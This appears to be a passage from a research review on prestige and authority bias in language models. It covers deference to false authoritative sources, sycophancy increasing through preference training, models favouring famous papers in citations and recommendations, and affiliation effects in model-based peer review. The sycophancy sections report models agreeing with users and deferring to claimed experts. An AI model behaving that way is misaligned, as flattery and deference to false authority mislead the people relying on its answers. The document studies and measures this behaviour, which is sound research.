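Reasoning protected R1 in mathematics and, to a lesser extent, in chemistry, where it could often work out the answer. In history and psychology, where a model has to know the answer already, R1 lost about as much accuracy as V3. The Bayesian account predicts this pattern, since it expects readers to rely more on sources when they are less able to check a claim themselves. However, the false authority should not have lowered accuracy this much if the models had given it only the weight it deserved.

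The second pair of models fits this pattern less well. A version of Llama 3.3 trained to reason like R1 lost more accuracy than ordinary Llama 3.3 in every subject except chemistry. Long reasoning seems to help only if the model reasons well enough to reach the answer on its own.

### Whether raters care about prestige

These studies varied the presence, number and relevance of citations in an answer, but they did not vary the prestige of the cited author or journal while keeping the rest of the answer the same. A rater who likes citations may not care whether they come from *Nature* or an obscure journal.

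Search Arena came closest, by comparing types of website. After accounting for the number of citations, users slightly favoured answers that cited technology sites such as Stack Overflow (0.073), community sites and blogs (0.061) and social media (0.057). They slightly disfavoured answers that cited Wikipedia (−0.071), perhaps because its articles were too broad or out of date for many questions. This doesn't look like a preference for high-status sources. But the study put *Nature*'s website in the same academic category as arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, so it could not have detected a preference for one over the other.

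Researchers may have different tastes. Zhao and colleagues asked four researchers to compare SciArena with commercial chatbots, and the four trusted papers more than the blogs and media articles that the chatbots sometimes cited. Four people are too few to show how researchers rate answers in general.

Several experiments on models vary the status of the source. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) found that 39.2 percent of models' recommendations changed when it swapped the signs of authority between high- and low-prestige papers. *Who Endorsed It?* found that models deferred more to endorsers with greater expertise. But Khurana and colleagues found that the prestige of the venue in a citation made almost no difference to models' errors.

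*GradeTrap* (2026) may help to explain why these results differ. It showed models a document with a conflicting answer and changed only the heading above that answer. The heading "peer review" had no clear effect, a heading for a teacher's review had some effect, and one for an official answer key had the largest, even though the instructions told the models to ignore these sources. Models may respond more to signs that an answer is correct than to prestige, since an answer key is supposed to be correct while a journal's name only suggests quality.

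Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment on the people who produce preference labels. It would show raters pairs of answers that were identical except that one cited a famous journal and the other an obscure one. If raters chose the answer citing the famous journal 52 percent of the time, researchers would need about 5,000 comparisons to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. Yet training on that preference with a β of 0.1 could raise the share of a model's answers that cite the famous journal from 50 to 69 percent.

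### Comparing models before and after preference training

Testing the same model at different stages of training is a more direct way to find out how ratings affect it. Most of these tests measure sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user says. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) traces sycophancy through the training stages of OLMo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, and *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) compares base and post-trained versions of models from five lineages.

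*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 agreed with users more than twice as often after DPO as before it. The increase persisted through a final stage of training on tasks whose answers a program can check.

No human raters chose the preferred answers in OLMo 3's preference data. In 125,000 pairs, the preferred answer was the one from the stronger model. In another 125,000, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 picked the better and worse answers, and 10,000 more pairs covered longer conversations. Training on only the GPT-4.1 pairs produced less sycophancy than training on only the first set. Preference training can therefore make a model more agreeable even when no person has rewarded agreement, and using an LLM judge doesn't necessarily make the problem worse.

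A model that has learned to agree with users hasn't necessarily learned to defer to sources. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) compared the two by giving models the same wrong answer, either from a "verified source" or from a user who claimed to be an expert. Kumar and Chopra identified the pattern of internal activity associated with each cue, then removed one pattern at a time. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5, removing the source pattern reduced agreement with the false source by 70 percentage points and agreement with the user by only 17. Removing the user pattern reduced agreement with the user by 42 points and with the source by 11. Two other models showed the same separation. Training could change one kind of deference and leave the other largely intact.

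Preference training plausibly increases both. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) suggests that this training rewards models for going along with whatever information is in the prompt, and that this habit may extend to claims attributed to experts. The paper did not test that explanation.

Some biases clearly predate the ratings. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) followed the same OLMo 3 model and measured an overall bias of 17.8 percent after pretraining, 35.8 percent after training on example answers, 46.2 percent after DPO and 51.5 percent after the final stage. What the paper calls deep bias made up 9.8 points of the original figure and stayed close to that level in later post-training. Nearly all the growth was in what it calls shallow bias.

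If deference to prestigious sources followed this pattern, it would begin in pretraining and grow at each later stage. Researchers could check this by running a test like Schuster and colleagues', which presents conflicting facts from named sources, on each of OLMo 3's released intermediate versions.

Such a test would need to record the probability the model gives each answer as well as the answer it chooses, because post-training may hide a preference without removing it. In some peer-review audits, models gave papers similar scores, but the underlying probabilities still favoured prestigious institutions. Newer frontier models have lower flip rates when they recommend papers, but they also differ from older models in size and pretraining, so better post-training may not be the reason.

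## Which papers language models cite and recommend

A language model that suggests mostly famous papers may know them better than other papers, prefer their content, or be responding to the standing of their authors and journals. Its suggestions alone can't show which. Three kinds of experiment help separate these explanations. One asks models for references from memory, another offers a fixed set of papers with the status cues hidden, and a third changes the status cues while keeping titles and abstracts the same.

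### References from memory

Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, collected 166 machine learning papers that appeared online after GPT-4's training data ended. They hid the references in each paper's introduction and asked GPT-4 to suggest a reference for each gap. Over five runs, about 64 percent of the suggestions matched a real paper in Semantic Scholar, a database of academic literature. The median citation count of the matched papers was 1,326 higher than that of the original references.

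GPT-4's suggestions were somewhat older, which gave them longer to collect citations, but the citation gap remained when the researchers compared papers from the same period and when they allowed for title length, number of authors and venue. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 showed the same pattern. Most of the suggestions had citation links to the human authors' references or to each other, so they were more than a stock list of classics. GPT-4 did not clearly favour prestigious venues. When its choice of venue differed from the human authors', it favoured NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but also arXiv and lesser-known venues.

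The preference for highly cited papers extends beyond computer science. Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, asked GPT-4o to suggest references for 10,000 papers from many fields. About 43 percent of its roughly 275,000 suggestions matched a real paper. About 90 percent of those matches were among the top 10 percent most cited papers in their field and year. More than 60 percent were in the top 1 percent, over twice the share among the human authors' references.

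Counting only real papers could exaggerate the gap, because a model is more likely to get a famous paper's details right. Suppose a model suggests equal numbers of famous and obscure papers, and gives recognisable details for 90 percent of the famous ones but only 30 percent of the obscure ones. Three-quarters of the suggestions that researchers can match to real papers will then be famous. To check for this, Algaba and colleagues compared the real suggestions for each paper with the same number of that paper's most cited references. The suggestions still had more citations.

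Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, audited ten commercial models in four fields. The references Naser could confirm had a median citation count of 359 to about 1,132, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for papers in those fields generally. But Naser asked for "the most important and influential papers" on a topic or for its most significant recent advances, and a human expert would also answer with highly cited papers. A fairer test is to compare a model's suggestion with what a human author cited in the same place.

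Naser's figures also suggest that more accurate models could be more biased towards famous papers. From GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5-mini, the share of references Naser could not confirm fell from 45 to 11 percent, while the median citation count rose from 743 to 1,036. From Claude Haiku 3.5 to 4.5, the unconfirmed share rose from 49 to 57 percent and the median fell from 743 to 362. A model can avoid inventing references by citing only papers it can reproduce reliably, and those tend to be famous. Two versions of Llama 4 did not follow this pattern, so it may not hold for all models.

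### How frequency alone could produce the bias

Algaba and colleagues suggest that models favour highly cited papers because these papers appear more often in the training text. Suppose two papers are equally relevant to a topic, but paper A appears 900 times in training text on that topic and paper B appears 100 times. As with conflicting facts, training pushes the model to reproduce these proportions, naming A 90 percent of the time and B 10 percent, whichever paper is more credible.

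So far the model would only match human habits, whereas the models in these studies exceeded them. But the way a program picks words can widen the gap. Many programs have a setting called temperature, T, which can make likely words likelier still:

share of A = 0.9^(1/T) / (0.9^(1/T) + 0.1^(1/T))

At a temperature of 1, the model cites A 90 percent of the time. At 0.5 this rises to almost 99 percent, and as the temperature approaches 0 the model cites only A. The model may also garble the citation to B so that it matches nothing in a database, which would remove B from the count.

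Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, found that a model's recall does improve with citations. Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of 20 topics in computer science. Of the 100 references, 15 were fully correct, 68 described a real paper with some errors, and 17 matched no known paper. Niimi then scored how closely each reference to a real paper resembled the true one, where 1 is a perfect match. The scores roughly followed this line:

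similarity = 0.129 + 0.088 × ln(citations)

This gives about 0.53 for a paper with 100 citations, 0.74 for one with 1,000 and 0.94 for one with 10,000. The least cited paper that GPT-4.1 reproduced almost perfectly had 1,248 citations, but a sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate of where reliable recall begins.

GPT-4.1 often gave a paper's correct title and first author but the wrong journal. Among the references with errors, it rarely named the right journal for papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations. If a model can't identify a paper's journal, the journal is unlikely to be why it chose the paper.

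Naser's audit also supports the frequency explanation. Models gave unconfirmed references less often in AI research (27 percent), which is abundant online, than in structural engineering (50 percent). Open-access papers, which anyone can read for free, made up 77 to 92 percent of each model's confirmed references, compared with 50 to 55 percent of published papers in a typical field. Free papers are easier for developers to collect as training text, but free access isn't a sign of prestige.

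None of these researchers counted how often the papers appeared in the training text, and a high citation count can reflect esteem as well as frequency. A better test would use papers that many authors mention but few respect, such as notorious retracted studies. If frequency is the cause, models should recall them as easily as respected papers mentioned equally often.

Frequency may explain which papers a model cites, but it explains less about how the model uses them. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) hid citations in 1,746 papers on language processing and had six models write replacement sentences. A language model then classified the purpose of each citation. The six models criticised the work they cited less often than human authors did, and they cited too many popular and older papers. The excess of popular and older papers was greater where a citation drew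 a contrast, because human authors more often cited recent, specialised work there.

A literature review written this way would give readers little warning about weak studies. The models may have believed the papers too readily, or post-training may have made their writing more polite. However, they cited fewer papers from the authors' social circle than human writers do.

### A fixed set of papers with the status hidden

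When a model is given a list of papers to choose from, a paper no longer benefits from being easy to recall. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Each paper had between 50 and 500 citations, which excluded obscure work and classics. The researchers kept the real titles and abstracts but invented the authors' names, assigned new years at random, and hid the venues and citation counts.

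Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each wrote 120 short reviews or position pieces. For each piece, the model saw a random set of 30 papers and could cite at most ten. The limit was needed to reveal preferences, because in trials without it, models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no detectable preference. Similarly, the models playing a professor had approved every request they saw on its own.

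In the experiment, the 12 most cited papers received between 23.3 and 30.2 percent of all citations, depending on the model. Random choice would have given the top 12 papers 15.6 percent, since luck alone puts some papers ahead. Each model left between 2 and 20 papers uncited, although it was shown each paper about 30 times. A paper with a one-in-three chance of being cited each time would go uncited all 30 times in only about one in 190,000 cases.

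Alemohammad and colleagues had hidden or randomised every sign of prestige, so displayed prestige could not explain the models' choices. To find out what did, they moved each title and abstract to a different record, with a different invented author and place in the list. The citations followed the text almost completely. Content accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in how often GPT-5 mini cited each paper, and the invented names and years for about 5 percent. All eleven models tended to favour work on core methods and neglect applied papers, such as one on 3D object detection.

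The models might still have recognised the papers and reproduced their real popularity. To test this, the researchers had models rewrite all the titles and abstracts, keeping almost no phrases from the originals. GPT-5 mini's preferences barely changed, with correlations of 0.96 to 1.00 between the old and new citation rates for the four cleanest rewrites. So it wasn't relying on exact wording, though it could have recognised a paper from its ideas.

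Experts' citations were less concentrated than the models', which suggests that the models' preferences are not simply those of any competent reader. Eight experts completed 53 of the same tasks, with the same panels and the same limit. Their 12 most cited papers received 18.9 percent of citations, close to the 18.7 percent expected from random choice over 53 tasks, while the models' top 12 received 24.5 to 31.9 percent on those tasks. The models' preferences remained when they, like the experts, only selected papers and did not write about them.

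Alemohammad and colleagues estimate that any shared preference among the experts was at most 7.5 percent as strong as the average model's. The models and the experts therefore chose differently, but this doesn't establish who chose better, because the experts are a weak standard for good selection. One expert did 41 of the 53 tasks, and the experts' choices could look random because they saw little difference between the papers or chose quickly.

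The models' citation choices were far more similar to one another than to the experts'. The correlation between two models' citation rates averaged 0.65, and it was nearly as high for models from different companies as for models from the same company. Dividing the work equally among all eleven models would remove only 28 percent of the excess overlap between their reference lists. Recommendations of the same paper by three chatbots therefore don't count as three independent opinions.

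#### Repeated rounds

The researchers then tested what would happen if models kept citing one another's work. Eight of the models went through 12 rounds, and the texts a model wrote in each round were added to the set it could cite in the next. By the last round, generated texts outnumbered real papers by eleven to one. The average chance that a real paper would be cited when it appeared in a panel had risen from 33 to 63 percent, but real papers appeared so rarely that their share of all citations had fallen from 100 to 15.6 percent.

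The models' preference for real papers need not have grown. Suppose a model can cite one paper from a panel of 30, and is five times as likely to pick a given real paper as a given generated one. If all 30 are real, each has a 3 percent chance. If only two are real, each of those two has a 13 percent chance, because most of the other papers are generated and less likely to be picked. Within single rounds, each additional real paper in a panel lowered the others' chances by up to 3 percentage points, as we would expect if the preference stayed constant. This pattern differs from the Matthew effect, since a citation in one round did not make a paper more likely to appear in the next.

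Models agreed much less about which generated texts to cite (a correlation of 0.20) than about which real papers to cite (0.68). This difference would arise if the models had learned what to cite from their training text, because nothing in that text cites the generated ones. But the generated texts were all reviews and position pieces, so they may also have lacked the contrast between core methods and applications that the models responded to in real papers. Alemohammad and colleagues don't settle where the shared preference comes from.

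### The same paper with different metadata

Most search tools show venues and citation counts, and hiding these signs of prestige can't show how models react to them. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, by Uthman Jinadu and colleagues, tests that reaction directly. The researchers wrote 250 questions in 25 areas of computer science and paired each question with ten real papers of varied standing. They gave eight models each paper's title, abstract, year, venue and citation count, along with its authors' affiliations and h-indexes (a researcher with an h-index of 40 has written 40 papers with at least 40 citations each). Each model then recommended one paper per question.

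One version kept all this information genuine. Another swapped the metadata of high- and low-status papers. For example, it switched the details of a 767-citation paper from a leading language-processing conference with those of a 60-citation paper from a little-known journal. A further version gave papers of middling status inflated h-indexes and citation counts and attached them to elite universities and venues. The titles and abstracts stayed the same in every version. The experiment used three sets of instructions and produced 17,898 usable recommendations.

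Swapping the metadata changed 39.2 percent of recommendations, and inflating it changed 21.7 percent. The study's measure of susceptibility is the average of the two rates.

| Model | Changed after a swap | Changed after inflation | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.4% | 12.4% | 17.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.8% | 11.6% | 18.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.9% | 15.5% | 21.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33.2% | 14.0% | 23.6% |
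| Mistral 7B | 49.7% | 22.0% | 35.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 41.9% | 35.4% | 38.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51.6% | 28.8% | 40.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.2% | 35.2% | 49.2% |

These rates probably overstate the effect of status, because a model may recommend a different paper when asked again with nothing changed. Jinadu and colleagues used each model's normal settings, which allow this variation, and did not repeat the unchanged version to measure it. The LLM judges that Ye and colleagues tested changed 7 to 14 percent of their verdicts on a repeat, with only two answers to choose from.

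The direction of the changes is more informative. Random variation would affect the genuine and swapped versions alike, so it can't explain a consistent shift from one group of papers to another.

| Original standing of the paper | Share of candidates | Recommended with genuine metadata | Recommended after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 30% | 52.1% | 32.5% |
| Middle | 30% | 20.8% | 29.0% |
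| Low | 20% | 11.8% | 20.2% |
| Recent (2024–2026) | 20% | 15.3% | 18.3% |

Top papers lost most of their lead when they lost their credentials. A rough calculation can divide that lead between content and metadata. Suppose good content adds c percentage points to the top papers' 30 percent share, genuine metadata adds m points, and a swap turns the gain from metadata into an equal loss:

30 + c + m = 52.1

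30 + c − m = 32.5

Then c is about 12 and m about 10, so metadata would account for nearly half of the lead. Some of the rest may also come from fame, because the models could have recognised well-known papers from their titles.

Inflated credentials helped much less. When a recommendation changed after inflation, 68.2 percent of the changes went to a paper with a higher overall status score. But models chose the inflated papers only 27.1 percent of the time, against 25.6 percent by chance, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose them slightly less often than chance. Inflation may have helped so little because the models could still choose papers of genuinely high status. After a swap, only 40.9 percent of the changes went to a paper with a higher score, so the models were not simply picking the paper with the best credentials.

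### Which status cues mattered

To build that score, Jinadu and colleagues first ran a pilot with three small open models. Each model chose among ten entries with the same title and abstract but different metadata, so it had nothing else to go on. A statistical model of 15,000 observations then gave each cue a weight:

| Status cue | Weight |
|---|---|
| Venue | 0.35 |
| Median h-index of the authors | 0.29 |
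| Highest h-index among the authors | 0.19 |
| Citation count | 0.14 |
| Affiliation | 0.03 |

The weights add up to 1, so they show the relative importance of the cues, not how strongly the models responded to them. The response was modest. Raising the venue's prestige by one standard deviation increased a paper's odds of selection by about 24%, and all the cues together explained only a small part of the models' choices.

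The researchers suggest that venue matters most because names such as "NeurIPS" are short, common and often appear near judgements of quality in academic writing. The pilot also shows that affiliation adds little once a model can see the venue and the authors' h-indexes. This is not enough to support the researchers' claim that the near-zero weight for affiliation contradicts the view that institutional prestige drives bias in language models. A university's name could matter more when it is the only cue, as in some tests of peer review, and the pilot included none of the frontier models.

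### Telling models to ignore status

The simplest remedy for a model's unwanted use of status is to tell it to stop. Jinadu and colleagues tried a mild instruction and a strong one. The mild instruction was to judge only technical contribution, methodology and relevance, and to disregard fame, institutions, h-indexes and citation counts. The strong one was to ignore all signs of prestige and rely solely on the abstract.

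| Instruction | Recommendations that changed after a swap | Explanations that mentioned status |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2% | 31.6% |
| Mild | 41.9% | 13.4% |
| Strong | 31.4% | 7.6% |

The strong instruction cut mentions of status by about three-quarters but cut the number of changed recommendations by less than a third. Someone who checked for bias by reading the explanations would think the instruction worked much better than it did. However, both instructions also required the models to justify their choice on technical grounds, so fewer mentions of status were to be expected. The count of status mentions also included words such as "impactful" and "recent", which don't always refer to prestige.

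The mild instruction made the three frontier models worse. The share of recommendations that changed after a swap rose from 21.2 to 26.0 percent for GPT-5.4, from 27.6 to 32.0 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, and from 26.4 to 28.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. None of these increases was statistically significant alone, but the combined increase of 3.9 points was. Four of the five open models improved, as did GPT-4o-mini, a smaller commercial model.

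The study doesn't establish why this happened. One possible reason is that the mild instruction didn't mention venue, the strongest cue in the pilot, so models that followed it may have relied on venue more. The strong instruction did mention venues, and it reduced the rate in all eight models. Another possibility is that the mild instruction made the frontier models' choices less stable in general. Without repeats of the unchanged version, more random variation would look the same as more bias.

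Neither instruction did much to reduce how often recommendations changed when credentials were inflated. Even the strong one lowered the share that changed only from 21.8 to 21.0 percent. The researchers see this as a weakness that people could exploit by exaggerating a paper's standing. But much of that 21 percent may be random variation, which an instruction about prestige would not remove.

Instructions have had limited success against gender bias too. *Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2025) gave four models lists of real papers with invented male or female authors. GPT-4o favoured papers by men when one gender outnumbered the other, and most of the models sometimes favoured whichever gender was in the majority. Instructions to correct these biases reduced them only modestly. No model showed a significant gender bias when the list was balanced, so the other papers on a list can matter as much as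 the instruction.

### Whether status is a fair reason to recommend a paper

A researcher may be glad that a model considers where a paper appeared. An abstract doesn't show whether the experiments were sound, but acceptance by a selective conference means that a few specialists have at least reviewed the paper. Ten of the study's 25 sample questions ask for the "best" methods, which seems to invite a judgement of quality. On the Bayesian account, a model that has only the abstract should give the venue some weight.

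Jinadu and colleagues reply that the user asked which paper best addressed the question, and that the model changed its answer because of status without saying so. They would not call it bias if the user had asked for highly cited or otherwise authoritative work.

Their reply is convincing about relevance, because a reader can usually tell from the abstract whether a paper is about translating rare languages, and the venue adds almost nothing. It is less convincing about quality, because the weight that venues and citations deserve depends on how well they predict reliability. The replication record suggests that they predict it poorly, although that record comes mostly from the social and behavioural sciences. If metadata accounted for nearly half of the top papers' lead, the models gave it more weight than this evidence justifies.

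The result under the strong instruction is a better answer to the objection, because a user who tells a model to ignore venues and citation counts has decided that they aren't acceptable grounds for this recommendation. Changing them still altered up to 31.4 percent of the models' choices, though some of those changes may have been random.

A search tool could avoid the problem by hiding the metadata from the model while it ranks the papers, then showing it beside the results so readers can decide how much a venue or citation count should matter. Attention would still be spread unevenly, because the models that Alemohammad and colleagues tested converged on the same papers without seeing any metadata.

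## Language models as peer reviewers, tested with changed author names and institutions

A peer reviewer reads the whole manuscript, so it has less reason to rely on an author's name than a search tool that sees only abstracts. Several teams have tested whether language models reviewing papers rely on names anyway. Most found an effect, usually small, and two found none.

### One model, ten papers and 402,500 responses

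In the most detailed audit, *Prestige over merit*, Howell and colleagues tested only GPT-4o-mini. They used ten papers from early 2025 issues of *PNAS*, a leading multidisciplinary journal, on subjects from applied mathematics to political science. Each version of a paper listed one invented author at either one of two elite universities or one of two less prestigious ones nearby.

Acting first as an editor, the model scored the paper from 1 to 100 and decided whether to reject it without review. Then, as a specialist reviewer, it scored the paper, wrote comments and recommended whether to reject it. These five prompts produced 400,000 responses, and a version with no author produced another 2,500.

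Howell and colleagues published the study in September 2025 and a revision in August 2026. The table shows the effect of replacing an elite university with a less prestigious one.

| Outcome | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Editor's score | −1.6% | −1.0% |
| Editor rejects without review | +0.02 points | +0.02 points |
| Reviewer's score | −0.6% | −0.6% |
| Reviewer recommends rejection | +0.5 points | +0.5 points |

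The revised figures amount to a change of less than one point for a paper that would otherwise score 80. The share of rejection recommendations rose from 6.7 to 7.2 percent.

The estimates changed little in the revision, but their interpretation is very different. The 2025 abstract stressed that papers from low-prestige universities faced a significantly higher risk of rejection, despite only modest differences in their scores. In the revision, the reliable finding is that these papers received lower scores, and most of the rejection effects are unreliable.

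The main reason is that Howell and colleagues ran many tests. If a team runs 65 independent tests where no effect exists, and each has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^65, or about 96 percent. The revision therefore applies the Holm correction, which ranks the results by p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no effect. The smallest of the 65 p-values must be below 0.05/65, or about 0.0008, the next below 0.05/64, and so on until one fails.

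The overall effect on rejection was barely significant before any correction (p = 0.045). The 2025 version also reported a significant rejection penalty in biology, but in the revision its p-value is 0.062. The lower editor scores remained significant after correction in all three groups of subjects, with penalties of 0.5 percent in the physical sciences, 1.1 percent in biology and 1.7 percent in the social sciences. This pattern doesn't fit Howell and colleagues' suggestion that affiliation matters most in biology because biologists depend on well-equipped laboratories.

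Changing the affiliation from an elite to a less prestigious university raised the rejection rate by 1.6 points more for women than for men, the one rejection effect that survived.

The audit is a limited test of rejection because *PNAS* had already published all ten papers, so few were close to being rejected. The editor never rejected a paper in the physical or social sciences without review. Its overall rate of 10 percent therefore suggests that it rejected one biology paper almost every time, whoever the author was. Howell and colleagues expect a larger penalty for borderline submissions. The large number of responses makes the averages for these ten papers precise, but it doesn't show how the model would treat other papers.

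Naming any author made more difference than the choice of university. Compared with the anonymous version, the estimated rejection rate was 1.7 points lower for a white man at an elite university and 1.2 points lower for one at a less prestigious university. GPT-4o-mini thus treated the less prestigious author slightly better than an anonymous one. Human reviewers in the finance experiment were harsher when they saw Inoua's name than when the paper was anonymous.

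### What 8,000 invented CVs can show about training text

To look for the source of the bias, Howell and colleagues had a model write five CVs for each combination of name, university and field, for a total of 8,000. The prompts did not describe the person's achievements, so the model had to fill them in from associations it had learned.

Those associations strongly favoured elite universities. The estimates imply that imaginary scientists there had about 2.7 times as many publications and 3.8 times as many citations as those at the other universities, and that their odds of having tenure, a permanent academic post, were about 26 times higher. In reality, tenure is more common at less research-intensive institutions, so the model had not simply learned the true statistics. Perhaps web pages that mention an elite university are mostly about its well-known senior professors.

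The CVs are direct evidence that a language model associates elite universities with success, which the experiments on invented sources and random strings could not establish. They are weaker evidence about why GPT-4o-mini marked papers down, because a different model, GPT-4.1-nano, wrote the CVs. Both models had also been through post-training, so the CVs can't show whether the associations came from the pretraining corpus.

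An association that appears in CVs may also have little influence on reviews. In the CVs it invented, the model gave tenure to 54.6 percent of the men and 31.1 percent of the women, compared with 53.7 and 40.8 percent in American data. But an author's gender changed average review scores by 0.2 percent or less. Post-training may have taught the models to ignore gender when they judge someone's work but not when they invent a person.

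### Ratings and the probabilities behind them

*Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) is the audit with the widest range of models. It used 252 submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference, half of them accepted and half rejected. Nine models reviewed each paper attributed to authors at eight higher-ranked and eight lower-ranked universities, with a male and a female name for each university. Each paper therefore had 16 higher-ranked and 16 lower-ranked versions, and comparing every higher-ranked version with every lower-ranked one gives 256 comparisons per paper.

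They recorded two kinds of rating. The hard rating is the whole number from 1 to 10 that the model actually gives, which is the one it considers most probable. The soft rating is an average of all ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives to each:

soft rating = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + ... + 10 × P(10)

For example, suppose a paper is listed under a higher-ranked university, and a model rates it 6 with probability 0.80 and 7 with probability 0.20. When the same paper is listed under a lower-ranked university, the probabilities are 0.81 and 0.19. The hard ratings tie at 6, but the soft ratings are 6.20 and 6.19, so the higher-ranked university wins.

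For accepted papers, the hard ratings from Ministral 8B, a small model from Mistral, favoured the higher-ranked university in 4.3 percent of comparisons and the lower-ranked one in 1.5 percent, with ties in the other 94.2 percent. Its soft ratings favoured the higher-ranked university in 68.6 percent and the lower-ranked one in 26.6 percent. Macharla Vasu and colleagues conclude that post-training may make a model's final ratings look neutral without removing a strong underlying preference.

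But a win rate measures how often one side scores higher, not by how much. If every comparison looked like the invented example, the higher-ranked university would win 100 percent of soft comparisons, each by a hundredth of a point. Rounding alone would then hide the preference in the hard ratings, even in a model with no post-training.

If post-training were hiding a stronger preference, we might expect the soft ratings to be more one-sided than the hard ones, excluding ties. The last two columns below show the percentage of non-tied comparisons that the higher-ranked universities won, which we calculated from the published win rates for accepted papers. The study reports no soft ratings for the two commercial models.

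| Model | Hard wins, higher and lower | Soft wins, higher and lower | Share of untied hard comparisons | Share of untied soft comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 4.3% and 1.5% | 68.6% and 26.6% | 74% | 72% |
| Mistral Small | 14.0% and 5.5% | 65.3% and 29.8% | 72% | 69% |
| QwQ 32B | 22.7% and 9.8% | 49.8% and 29.6% | 70% | 63% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 13.6% and 9.5% | 52.8% and 44.5% | 59% | 54% |
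| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 12.8% and 9.4% | 53.0% and 44.1% | 58% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7% and 1.1% | 56.8% and 27.7% | 61% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.5% and 2.0% | 52.1% and 35.4% | 56% | 60% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.3% and 6.2% | – | 71% | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2% and 7.4% | – | 77% | – |

The soft ratings broke most of the ties but usually did not make the remaining comparisons more one-sided. With rejected papers included, the hard ratings were more one-sided in 12 of 14 cases. The jump from 4.3 to 68.6 percent is therefore poor evidence of masking. These results don't rule masking out, though, because the soft comparisons include many tiny differences that could go either way by chance. A better test would compare the same model before and after post-training.

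The hard win rates also give a rough estimate of the effect's size. If each win was by one point, Ministral's average rating was about 0.03 points higher for the higher-ranked universities (4.3 percent minus 1.5 percent). The difference was about 0.09 points for GPT-4o-mini and about 0.18 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. On a paper rated around 7, GPT-4o-mini's difference is a little over 1 percent, close to what Howell and colleagues found for the same model.

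Small differences can still change decisions about borderline papers. QwQ 32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, put 21.4 percent of the rejected papers above the acceptance threshold when they listed a higher-ranked university and 17.5 percent when they listed a lower-ranked one. It put 3.2 percent of the accepted papers below the threshold with the higher-ranked university and 7.9 percent with the lower-ranked one. In both groups, the university made a difference of about 4 or 5 papers in every hundred.

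The author's own career had a larger effect. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues listed either 100 publications at top venues or none for an author, the author with 100 was rated higher in at least 20 to 50 percent of comparisons, depending on the model, and rarely lower. Most models also favoured a senior researcher over an undergraduate. Human reviewers likewise responded more to eminent individuals than to universities.

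Some of the reviews openly mentioned the university. In one, Gemini wrote that the University of Lagos "raises a flag for potential resource constraints", while another review called an affiliation with Carnegie Mellon a good sign. Others gave an author from a little-known university the benefit of the doubt, assuming this might be a first submission.

### Famous names

Tests with invented authors can't show how a model reacts to someone who appears in its training text. *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested this with real economists. The researchers first asked four models to rate 1,220 anonymous texts on a six-point scale, from definite rejection to acceptance without changes. The texts were 1,000 papers from ranked economics journals, 100 from unranked ones and 120 written by AI. All four tended to give higher ratings to papers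 from higher-ranked journals, so they were responding to something in the text, whether its substance or its polish.

The test of names and universities used 330 of the published papers. Each appeared once without an author, 20 times under different names and six times under different universities, for 8,910 versions in all. Ten of the names belonged to leading economists, five men and five women, and the other ten were random.

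GPT-4o-mini rated papers 0.39 points higher under the name of a leading male economist than with no name. That is about a tenth of its average rating, and more than the gap between its ratings for papers from the top 25 journals and papers from journals ranked 51st to 75th. Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.3 also favoured the famous economists, while Claude 3.5 Haiku did not. Random names made no significant difference, so the effect depended on who the author was.

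All three of these models rated papers attributed to leading women in economics lower than those attributed to leading men. The five best-known women in the field may be less famous than the five best-known men, which could explain part of the gap. The models did not mark papers down for random female names.

All four models rated papers from MIT and Harvard higher than anonymous ones. Gemma rated papers from universities in Singapore, Thailand and South Africa lower than anonymous ones, and Claude did so for the Thai university. Famous universities affected Claude's ratings but famous author names did not, which suggests that a model can have one kind of prestige bias without the other.

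A later study of famous names, *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring* (Sajeva and Merialdo, 2026), is harder to interpret. Sajeva and Merialdo had four models score abstracts from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, such as the clarity of the research question. They attached the names of well-known researchers to 1,000 abstracts, and on another 500 they gave the first author an invented CV that was either impressive or unimpressive. Famous names tended to raise scores, unimpressive CVs tended to lower them, and impressive CVs had the weakest effect. The smallest model, Llama 3 8B, was generally the least affected, perhaps because it contains less information about researchers and institutions.

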